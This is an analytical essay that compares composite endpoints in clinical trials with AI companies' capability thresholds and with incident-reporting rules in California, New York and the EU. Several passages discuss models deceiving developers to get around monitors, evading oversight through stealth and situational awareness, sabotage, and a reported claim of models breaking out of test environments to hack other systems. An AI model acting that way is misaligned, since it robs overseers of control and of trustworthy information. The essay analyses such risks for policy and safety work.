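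Some evidence suggests that the choice of components also affects a trial's chance of success. Cordoba and colleagues cite a survey in which composites that included an event that depends on a doctor's decision, such as admission to hospital, had more than twice the odds of a significant result. In nine of the 20 trials that combined death with admission, doctors knew which treatment the patient was receiving.

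### Reporting and weighting

The easiest remedy is to publish full results for every component, as the FDA recommends. Cordoba and colleagues want a table with a confidence interval for each component and, ideally, a row for every combination of events, which means 31 rows for five components. They also want the conclusion to state the result for the most important component.

Such a table would help with a trial like CLEAR, which tested the cholesterol drug bempedoic acid using a four-part composite endpoint. The overall result was strongly positive. Pocock and colleagues point out that the benefit came mainly from fewer heart attacks and procedures to reopen arteries, while cardiovascular deaths were slightly more common on the drug. A reader still has to decide how many avoided procedures would make up for a death.

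Weighting the components puts that decision into the analysis. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each arm. In the control arm, 4 die and 20 others are admitted to hospital, while in the treated arm, 6 die and 10 others are admitted. If each death counts as 1, which arm does better depends on the weight given to a hospital admission.

| Weight of one admission | Control arm total | Treated arm total | Better arm |
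|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 16 | Treated |
| 0.25 | 9 | 8.5 | Treated, just |
| 0.1 | 6 | 7 | Control |

The arms come out equal if an admission counts for a fifth as much as a death. Pocock and colleagues say that trialists have rarely used weights because they are hard to agree on and complicate the analysis. But leaving weights out is still a choice of weights, because the standard analysis of first events treats every component as equally severe, as Hara, van Klaveren and colleagues observe. Equal weighting is the top row of the table, and it is probably the least defensible of the three.

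Weights would be riskier still in a capability threshold. A developer that averages a model's scores across several abilities is using weights, even if it didn't choose them deliberately. A model that is excellent at the most dangerous task and poor at the others could then score below the threshold. Counting the threshold as crossed when a model meets any one of the conditions prevents this.

### The win ratio, step by step

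Ranking the components avoids having to weight them. Everyone can agree that death is worse than a hospital admission without agreeing how much worse, and the win ratio uses only the order. An early account, *The win ratio* (Wang, Ariti and colleagues, 2011), proposed matching each treated patient with a control patient of similar risk. Trialists now usually compare every treated patient with every control patient.

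Take an imaginary trial with three patients in each arm.

| Patient | Arm | What happened | Observed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Treated | Nothing | 24 months |
| B | Treated | Went into hospital in month 10 | 24 months |
| C | Treated | Died in month 18 | 18 months |
| X | Control | Died in month 6 | 6 months |
| Y | Control | Went into hospital in month 4 | 24 months |
| Z | Control | Nothing | 12 months (joined late) |

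Each pair of patients is compared first on survival and then, if they tie, on time spent out of hospital, counting only the months when both were under observation. The results below are for the treated patient in each pair.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Win (X died) | Win (Y went into hospital) | Tie |
| **B** | Win (X died) | Win (Y went into hospital sooner) | Loss (B went into hospital) |
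| **C** | Win (X died sooner) | Loss (C died) | Tie |

C and Z tie because C died in month 18 and the investigators have no information about Z after month 12. The treated patients have five wins and two losses, which gives a win ratio of 2.5. The win difference, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, is 33 percentage points.

The win ratio can change with the length of observation, even when the treatment and the patients stay the same. If the investigators had followed Z for the full 24 months and nothing had happened, C would lose to Z, and the win ratio would fall to 5/3, or about 1.7. If they had stopped the whole trial at 12 months, C would still be alive and would beat Y, giving six wins, one loss and a win ratio of 6. Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints*, suggest fixing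 one period for everyone, such as 24 months, so that the ratio at least refers to something definite. Serious events usually decide more of the pairs as that period gets longer.

The size of a win ratio is hard to translate into a benefit for patients. In ATTR-ACT, a trial of the heart drug tafamidis, the win ratio was 1.70. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra, 2023) reports that conventional analyses of the same trial found a reduction in risk of 20% to 30%. A doctor also can't work out from the ratio how many patients need treatment for one to benefit.

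Rankings can also be circular. Suppose three patients on drug A score 2, 4 and 9 on a scale where higher is better, three on drug B score 1, 6 and 8, and three on drug C score 3, 5 and 7. If every patient on one drug is compared with every patient on another, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in five of nine pairs. Thomsen and colleagues warn that this makes it risky to compare treatments across trials.

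### When the lowest rank decides

Ranking the components was meant to stop mild events from dominating the result, but it often fails. Most patients in most trials survive and stay out of hospital, so most pairs of patients are still tied when investigators reach the lowest-ranked component.

TRILUMINATE assigned 350 patients with a leaking heart valve to a repair through a catheter or to drugs alone. It ranked death or valve surgery first, then admission for heart failure, then an improvement of at least 15 points on a questionnaire about symptoms and quality of life. Patients who had the repair won 37% of pairs, lost 25% and tied 38%, for a win ratio of 1.48. Wins minus losses came to 0.8 percentage points on death or surgery, −3.0 on admissions and 14.4 on the questionnaire. Patients knew whether they had had the repair when they filled in the questionnaire.

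Ajufo and colleagues prefer to report the win odds, which count half the ties as wins for each side and come to 1.28 in this trial. Pocock and colleagues find the win odds unhelpful and prefer the win difference. With either measure, a reader would still need the breakdown by rank to see that the whole benefit came from the questionnaire.

DAPA-MI, a more extreme case, tested dapagliflozin in 4,017 people who had had a heart attack. Its original endpoint was cardiovascular death or admission for heart failure. Too few of these events occurred, so the investigators, who had not seen the results by arm, switched to a ranking of seven outcomes, from death down to losing at least 5% of body weight. The win ratio was 1.34 and highly significant. Weight loss contributed nearly 5 points to the win difference, while none of the top four outcomes contributed more than 0.3. The hazard ratio for the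 original endpoint was 0.95, with a wide confidence interval. Pocock and colleagues doubt that the analysis captured a meaningful benefit, because doctors already knew that dapagliflozin causes weight loss.

Ranking the components can also give too much weight to the top one. Thomsen and colleagues imagine a trial in which every treated patient lives slightly longer than every control patient but suffers a severe non-fatal event that no control patient has. The treatment wins every pairwise comparison on survival, so the severe events don't affect the result.

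The win ratio is still fairly rare in some fields. Shi, Lindsell and Liu (2024), in *Trends in use of composite endpoints in clinical trials*, found it or a similar ranking method in 4.7% of acute heart failure trials and 1.9% of COVID-19 trials whose main outcome was a composite. New trials continue to adopt it. CHIP-BCIS3, which is testing a heart pump during high-risk artery procedures, uses it partly to rank benefits and harms together (*Percutaneous Left Ventricular Unloading During High-Risk Coronary Intervention*).

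### Ordered levels

Investigators can also rank outcomes by severity and record only the worst one each patient reaches. SOS-AMI, a trial of a drug that patients inject themselves when they suspect another heart attack, ranks six outcomes, from death within seven days to no event. Shi and colleagues found scales of this kind in about a quarter of the COVID-19 trials with a composite main outcome and in only 2.3% of the heart failure trials. They suggest that COVID-19 researchers adopted them because the World Health Organization and others had published a common scale early in the pandemic. Many of those researchers then split the scale into two categories, because a yes-or-no result is easier to explain.

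OpenAI's High and Critical levels similarly rank abilities by severity, without requiring anyone to decide how many of the milder ones equal one of the worse. The win ratio can't be used to judge a single model because it compares groups. It could be used in an uplift study that ranks volunteers by how far they get with a task. But if almost nobody completes the hardest steps, nearly every pairwise comparison will depend on the easy ones, as it did on the questionnaire in TRILUMINATE.

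A similar problem can arise with ranked capability levels. Tests for the most dangerous ability are usually the hardest to run and the most likely to be inconclusive. If a developer reports only the highest level its model has definitely reached, readers can mistake an inconclusive result at the next level for a negative one. The developer can prevent this by reporting each level as reached, not reached, or undetermined.

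## The conditions inside current capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a High and a Critical level in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Four of these six levels join two conditions with "or". The exceptions are the High levels for biology and chemistry and for self-improvement. The first covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and the second covers a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

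The current wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI plans to revise it but still used it to classify Astra in September 2026. The table paraphrases the four joined levels. A zero-day exploit is a way of attacking a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system is one its owners have made difficult to attack.

| Level | One condition | The other condition |
|---|---|---|
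| High, cybersecurity | Automates complete operations against reasonably hardened targets | Automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations |
| Critical, cybersecurity | Given tools, develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help | Devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a broad goal |
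| Critical, biology and chemistry | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Connected to equipment, completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
| Critical, self-improvement | Is a superhuman research scientist | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |

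A model reaches High in cybersecurity by removing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, "including by" either kind of automation in the table. The word "including" suggests that these are examples and that a model could qualify another way. A trial's list of events is never open-ended like this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, treats automation as a requirement and warns that a model might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything. Whether such a model would count as High depends on how reviewers read "including".

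Each condition for Critical in cybersecurity also contains several requirements, all of which a model must meet. To meet the condition about exploits, a model must produce working exploits, at every severity, in many hardened systems and without human help. If reviewers have an independent 10% chance of failing to recognize that a model meets each of these four requirements, they will miss about 34% of the models that meet the condition. The critique calls the Critical level "extremely high" even without allowing for such errors.

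A category's name can also imply an "or". OpenAI puts biological and chemical threats in one category, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category, because biological threats could do more harm. This is like a trial that counts strokes and heart attacks but looks mainly for strokes. A model that is much better at chemistry than at biology could cross the threshold without anyone noticing.

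### How well the joined conditions match

Montori and colleagues' tests for a composite endpoint can be adapted to capability thresholds. For a threshold that joins two conditions, the tests are whether the conditions are about equally serious, whether a model is likely to meet one long before the other, and whether the same safeguards suit both.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity works fairly well as a composite. OpenAI worries that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by using exploits to break into military or industrial systems, and that defenders cannot predict new attack strategies. These dangers are similar in size. A model could have one ability without the other, since it might find flaws but be unable to plan a campaign, or plan an unfamiliar campaign around known flaws. The same safeguards can also cover both. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI requires protections that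 stop malicious users from developing zero-day exploits for critical systems and from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets.

The two conditions for High in cybersecurity lead to the same harm, a much larger volume of familiar kinds of attack. A complete operation usually includes exploiting some vulnerability, so a model will probably be able to automate that step before the whole operation. The safeguards would then begin when a model meets the narrower condition.

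The justification for the Critical threshold in biology and chemistry is less obvious. OpenAI says it is concerned that more people could create a new threat as severe as the most dangerous class of biological agents, which could kill millions. The condition about helping an expert fits that concern exactly. The condition about working without human help also covers "regulated" threats, which include known ones, so a model could be Critical without being able to create anything new. A fully automated process removes the need for skilled people, which may be a good reason to include known threats, but OpenAI doesn't give that reason beside the threshold.

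The two biological conditions also call for different safeguards. Stopping a malicious expert requires controlling what the model tells people, while stopping automated production requires controlling what equipment it can operate. For now, the framework prescribes the same response at every Critical level, which is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. A halt works equally well against both dangers, but once OpenAI writes a Critical standard for biology, that standard will have to address each of them.

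OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement combines two signs of fully automated AI research. OpenAI calls a superhuman research scientist the leading indicator, because it should appear before progress speeds up, and faster progress the lagging indicator, because it confirms that research has already been automated. The lagging indicator is useful if testers fail to recognise a superhuman researcher. The RENAAL kidney trial similarly counted both an early sign of kidney damage and kidney failure itself.

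The weakness of this condition is that it takes so long to confirm. OpenAI gives the example of an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3 in four weeks. At that pace, three months would produce three generations of models before anyone could confirm that the acceleration had lasted several months. Halting development then would be too late to prevent much of the acceleration that OpenAI is worried about.

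### What a reader learns from "Critical"

The truth table below shows the result of every possible combination of conditions for the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, with an extra row and column for inconclusive tests.

| | New attacks: met | New attacks: not met | New attacks: undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploits: met** | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| **Exploits: not met** | Critical | Below Critical | Undetermined |
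| **Exploits: undetermined** | Critical | Undetermined | Undetermined |

Five of the nine combinations produce the label "Critical", so a reader who knows only the label cannot tell which abilities the model has. Only one combination justifies the label "below Critical". A developer that treats inconclusive tests as negative would apply "below Critical" to four combinations, three of them without enough evidence.

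In a real example, OpenAI explained Astra's Critical label by saying that the model can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the model's release, gives nearly the same explanation. The explanation closely follows the exploit condition, which puts Astra in the top row of the table. *Path to Astra* quotes the condition about new attack strategies but gives no separate finding on it, so readers can't tell which column Astra belongs in.

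This matters more for people outside OpenAI than for the company's own safeguards, which are meant to prevent both kinds of misuse. If a model could find flaws in critical software, the people who maintain it would try to find and repair them first. Repairs help less against a model that invents new attack strategies, because defenders also need to detect unfamiliar behaviour. If a successor to Astra gained the ability that Astra lacked, OpenAI could give it the same label, and these people would have no warning of the change.

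A label also means little without the name of the document that defines it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its companion document for legal duties, has separate risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Manipulation is not one of the areas in the *Preparedness Framework*, so a rating below High in every area there does not describe a model's ability to manipulate people.

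### Minimal sets and lower tiers at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines a Critical Capability Level as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess to do so". Every capability in a minimal set is necessary, so the capabilities are joined by "and", while different paths to the same harm are joined by "or".

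Suppose one path to harm requires abilities P and Q, and another requires R and S. A model is dangerous if it has both P and Q, or both R and S. To rule out the danger, testers need to show that one ability is missing from each path. They might show that the model lacks P and R, without testing Q or S. This helps when some abilities are much easier to test than others. But the method depends on having found all the important paths, because a model that lacks P and R could still cause harm by a path nobody thought of.

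Google DeepMind's published levels describe results but leave out the minimal sets of abilities needed to produce them. The cybersecurity level, for example, covers a model that provides enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Readers can't tell which abilities Google DeepMind considers necessary, or which missing ability led it to clear a particular model. OpenAI's wording is more useful because it names the abilities and then explains the harm separately.

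In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, a tier below its Critical Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. Unlike its alert thresholds, which only give warning, a Tracked Capability Level requires the company to assess the risk that remains after safeguards. At a Critical Capability Level the company must also produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

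There are two Tracked Capability Levels so far. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and applies when a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm. The Critical Capability Level in the same area concerns the same group, but requires additional expected harm on a severe scale. The tracked and critical levels therefore differ mainly in how much damage an attack would do, which reviewers have to estimate because a test of the model can't measure it directly.

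The other Tracked Capability Level covers models that might undermine human control. It requires both situational awareness (discovering and using relevant details of the setting the model runs in) and stealth (getting around basic oversight). Requiring both is sensible because a model that can evade oversight but can't detect when it is being monitored is more likely to be caught.

Requiring two abilities together usually raises the risk of missing a model that should count as over the threshold. Google DeepMind partly offsets this by lowering the standard of proof. A model reaches the level if its awareness and stealth mean that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Most thresholds require someone to show that a model has crossed them, but here doubt about the harm is enough once reviewers decide that the model has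 both abilities.

Google DeepMind also separates two developments in AI research that resemble the ones OpenAI combines. Its "acceleration" level applies when a model has been used to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Its "automation" level applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. The company recommends security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, using the research institute RAND's scale for how well a developer protects its model weights from theft.

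The difference comes from what a thief would gain. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's working methods, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. If the stolen model could replace whole research teams, a thief with enough computing power could quickly build much more capable systems. OpenAI's joined threshold does not allow this distinction. The companies also seem to expect the two capabilities to arrive in a different order. OpenAI treats faster progress as the later sign, while Google DeepMind puts acceleration on the lower tier. The comparison is inexact, however, because OpenAI requires progress to be five times as fast and Google DeepMind gives no figure.

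### Separate thresholds at Anthropic

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, each with its own safeguards. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect in July 2026 and is the newest version listed on an Anthropic page updated on 2 December.

A model crosses the lower threshold if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy existing types of weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic responds with filters that block dangerous exchanges, special access for trusted users, continual testing of these defences, and security controls.

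The higher threshold covers new weapons whose effects could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it when it can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic's example is a model that lets a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold to a wider range of uses. It also plans to identify the most worrying paths to these weapons and advise policymakers on detecting them.

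This pair roughly matches OpenAI's High level and the expert condition in its Critical level. OpenAI's expert condition is met if the model enables an expert to develop a new threat, whereas Anthropic's higher threshold requires that a team could use the model to both design and deploy the weapon. A model that helped with development but not deployment could therefore be Critical under OpenAI's framework and below Anthropic's higher threshold. Anthropic has no separate condition for a model that makes a biological threat without human help.

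The companies also use different baselines. For its higher threshold, Anthropic compares a model with the best AI available in 2023. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 for its High level in biology, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world that has no generative AI. Two companies' models could therefore both cross a "biology threshold" while providing quite different amounts of uplift.

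Separate thresholds let Anthropic set security according to who might steal a model. People who benefit from help with known weapons may have few resources, so its recommendations for the whole industry begin with precautions against opportunistic theft. People who could develop new weapons have money and skilled staff, so Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's level 4. Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning to recommend weaker security, a strengthened version of level 2, for its Critical Capability Level on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It argues that people with low to medium resources are unlikely to be able to steal a well-protected model.

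Anthropic does combine conditions in other thresholds, including the one for automated research. Its threshold for models that might sabotage human efforts requires that the model have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, and that people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. An unchanged model can therefore cross the threshold if a company gives it more important work. Testing before release cannot settle whether a model has crossed such a threshold, because its use may change months later.

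### Frameworks built on something else

Meta asks whether a model would uniquely enable a harmful scenario. "Uniquely" means that two conditions must hold: the model makes the scenario possible, and nothing else available does. If a rival releases an equally capable model, Meta's model may no longer meet the second condition, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

xAI's August 2025 framework set some limits on behaviour instead of ability. One of them required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information. A model can stay within such a limit because it knows little or because it refuses well, so the result doesn't show whether it would be dangerous if someone removed its safeguards. Microsoft and Amazon, in frameworks published in February 2025, used capability levels broadly like those of the three companies above.

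### Whether to join or separate

The usual argument for joining conditions in one threshold is precaution. That is a good reason to let either ability trigger the safeguards, but not to give both abilities the same label. Two separate thresholds with identical safeguards would trigger those safeguards in exactly the same cases, and readers would know which ability the model had.

A better argument for joining the conditions is that reviewers can be more confident that a model meets at least one of them than that it meets either one in particular. Suppose reviewers see a 60% chance that a model meets each of two conditions. If the two are independent, there is an 84% chance that it meets at least one. A developer that acts only when it is 80% sure would then apply safeguards under a joined threshold but not under two separate ones. This advantage shrinks if the abilities tend to appear together,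 and disappears if they always do. Skill at finding software flaws probably makes a model better at planning attacks too, so the figure for cybersecurity is likely to be well below 84%. Even so, a developer with separate thresholds should consider the chance that a model has crossed at least one of them, as well as the chance for each.

Separate thresholds make the most sense when the abilities call for different safeguards. Strict security is expensive and slows research, so a company that applies it to every worrying model will be tempted to set the threshold very high. A lower tier lets the company respond earlier and more cheaply. But each extra tier gives the company another boundary to argue about. It may accept that its model poses a significant risk and still have a strong incentive to conclude that the risk isn't severe.

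By these standards, OpenAI has good reason to keep the two conditions for Critical in cybersecurity together, since they are similarly serious and the same safeguards can address both. Its biological conditions would be better as separate thresholds, or at least with separate safeguards once the initial halt ends. The two signs of automated AI research belong together because each is evidence of the same change. However, the lagging indicator needs an earlier trigger, such as a few weeks of unusually fast progress, to leave OpenAI time to act.

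## Thresholds and reportable incidents in law

Lawmakers have so far let developers set most capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model counts as dangerous. Laws in California, New York and the European Union define which models are covered, what kind of harm the law is meant to prevent and which incidents a developer must report.

### California's SB 53

AGORA (2025), an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text of SB 53. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, must report serious incidents. Only developers that also have more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework. A start-up that trains a frontier model but has little revenue therefore has no duty to publish thresholds.

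A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also be doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, if a person did it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft
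- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition requires both a listed harm and a listed behaviour, which leaves gaps. A cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage probably falls outside it if a criminal closely directs the model, because a human was overseeing the attack. A thousand unconnected attacks that do $10 million of damage each also fall outside it, because no single incident is large enough.

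A better-designed exclusion lets developers disregard the risk from information that is already public, but only if that information is available from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers, which prevents one form of the "risk creep" that worries the Frontier Model Forum.

The events that developers must report are called critical safety incidents. There are four kinds, joined by "or".

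| What happened | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accessed, changed or took the model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk became real | Harm from that risk |
| Someone lost control of the model | Death or bodily injury |
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the behaviour must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased |

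As a composite endpoint, this list would fail Montori and colleagues' test of similar importance, because it puts a single injury alongside a disaster that kills thousands and a deception that harms nobody. The list is more defensible as a trigger for reporting, because the developer must respond to every item in the same basic way, by reporting it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

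The mixture becomes a problem when someone counts the incidents. From January 2027 the office must send the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. If the report gives only a total of six incidents, readers won't know how many involved deceptive models and how many were disasters. Separate totals for each kind would solve this. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk.

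The list also leaves out many near misses. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer has no duty to report the theft as such. Jacobs complains in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In California, a developer would have to report such a breakout only if it injured someone, caused catastrophic harm or involved deceiving the developer in a way that showed increased risk.

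SB 53 gives "critical safety incident" two meanings. The whistleblower section uses a broader definition, which covers models below the compute threshold and thefts of model weights that lead only to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects but does not widen what the company has to report. An employee could therefore be responsible for managing the risk of a "critical safety incident" that the company would never have to report as one.

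California lawmakers considered amendments that would have made developers disclose when a model exceeds their capability thresholds, according to a 2025 Assembly committee analysis. The final law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but it doesn't explicitly require them to state that a model has crossed a threshold. Another Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower" than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

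### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word as SB 53 does, so it has the same gaps. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that, unlike SB 53, New York's law exempts academic institutions and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

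The more important difference is the deadline for reporting. California gives a developer 15 days from when it discovers an incident. New York gives it 72 hours from when it either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Because of the second trigger, a company can't delay the deadline by putting off its determination. This is a sensible precaution, given that GovAI reports Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old version gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

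New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. The office could use those rules to define "loss of control", which neither state's law does.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines systemic risk without specifying a number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model is so widely used or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve.

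The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider, usually the developer, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

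A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. It sets reporting deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other harms. It also adds serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, with a five-day deadline. The deadlines do not follow severity, presumably because other people may need an urgent warning about a failing power grid.

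The definitions give different answers about the same event.

| Event | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Not reportable on that ground | Reportable under the Code |
| A model escapes control and seriously injures one person | Reportable | Reportable |
| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitors and nobody is harmed | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not reportable on that ground |
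| A criminal directs a model through a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage | Probably not reportable | Reportable |

A count of incidents in California will therefore not be comparable with a count in Europe, even if the same companies report to both.

Under the Code, providers set their own thresholds, called systemic risk tiers, for the four kinds of risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. They must base the tiers on capabilities, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

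OpenAI describes three tiers for each of these risks except manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Its top tiers for cyber offence and for chemical and biological threats repeat the joined conditions from its Critical levels. The loss-of-control tiers are much harder to measure. The highest requires a model to be better than the most expert humans at most complex projects and to show "nuanced situational awareness". Two careful reviewers could test the same model and disagree about whether its awareness was nuanced.

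### Compute triggers and capability triggers

Trialists face a similar choice between exact measurements and outcomes that matter directly. Blood sugar in the DREAM trial was measured exactly, but it matters to patients mainly because of the illness it may lead to. In TRILUMINATE, patients reported their symptoms on a questionnaire, but those who knew their treatment may have answered differently. Training compute, like blood sugar, is exact but indirect. A capability threshold is more like the questionnaire, because it is closer to the danger but depends on judgement.

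The great practical advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a model's abilities can be tested only once the model exists. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers. It has to favour definitions that are simple, that a company can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria well. Outsiders can estimate it from a company's hardware, but the developer holds the exact records. The review doesn't cover the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident, which depend more on judgement.

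A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate with time. Suppose better training methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, and a dangerous ability takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations today. Both American laws would cover a model with that ability. A year later, a developer could produce the same ability with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the American threshold. After five years it would take 5 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold too. And if compute becomes cheaper, more companies will train models that are above the threshold but unremarkable for their time. California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53, writing that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

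If compute serves only as a first filter, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, the threshold should be low enough to catch most models that might be dangerous. Catching a harmless model mainly creates paperwork and testing, but a dangerous model that the filter misses may get no scrutiny. The EU's design is better for this purpose because its threshold is lower than California's and the Commission can add a model that the filter misses. California officials would have to wait for the legislature to change the law.

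### Who can decide

Under SB 53, a developer sets its own capability thresholds and decides whether its model has crossed them. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to file a report, misleads the public or breaks its own framework. No state official can declare that a model has reached a dangerous level and order safeguards.

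SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague thresholds, because the state can fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework but the law sets no minimum standard for the thresholds. A company that promises strong safeguards at a precise, low capability level takes a greater legal risk than one that promises to "consider" safeguards at a high level. The law does limit later weakening of a framework, since a developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

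The European Commission has much more power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers who follow the Code still write their own tiers, but the Commission doesn't have to accept a provider's conclusion that its model is safe.

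### Proposals in Washington

In September 2026, a coalition of campaign groups argued in a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), that the government, not companies, should set binding safety standards. Members of Congress have since put forward three major proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has become law.

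| Proposal | Status | Who tests models | How the government decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version of a July bill | Independent verification organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Announced on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | Must approve a model before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Sets safety standards and can block release |

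The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original version on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It would have imposed heavier duties on larger developers and set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

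The MONITOR Act, a bill announced by Senator Adam Schiff, is closest to the way governments regulate medicines. A drug company can't sell a drug until the regulator agrees that the evidence from its trials is good enough. Hashim and colleagues say that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Requiring approval makes the developer responsible for resolving uncertainty. In California, a developer can release a model after an inconclusive test if its own framework allows it, whereas a regulator that issues licences could refuse until the developer produced better evidence.

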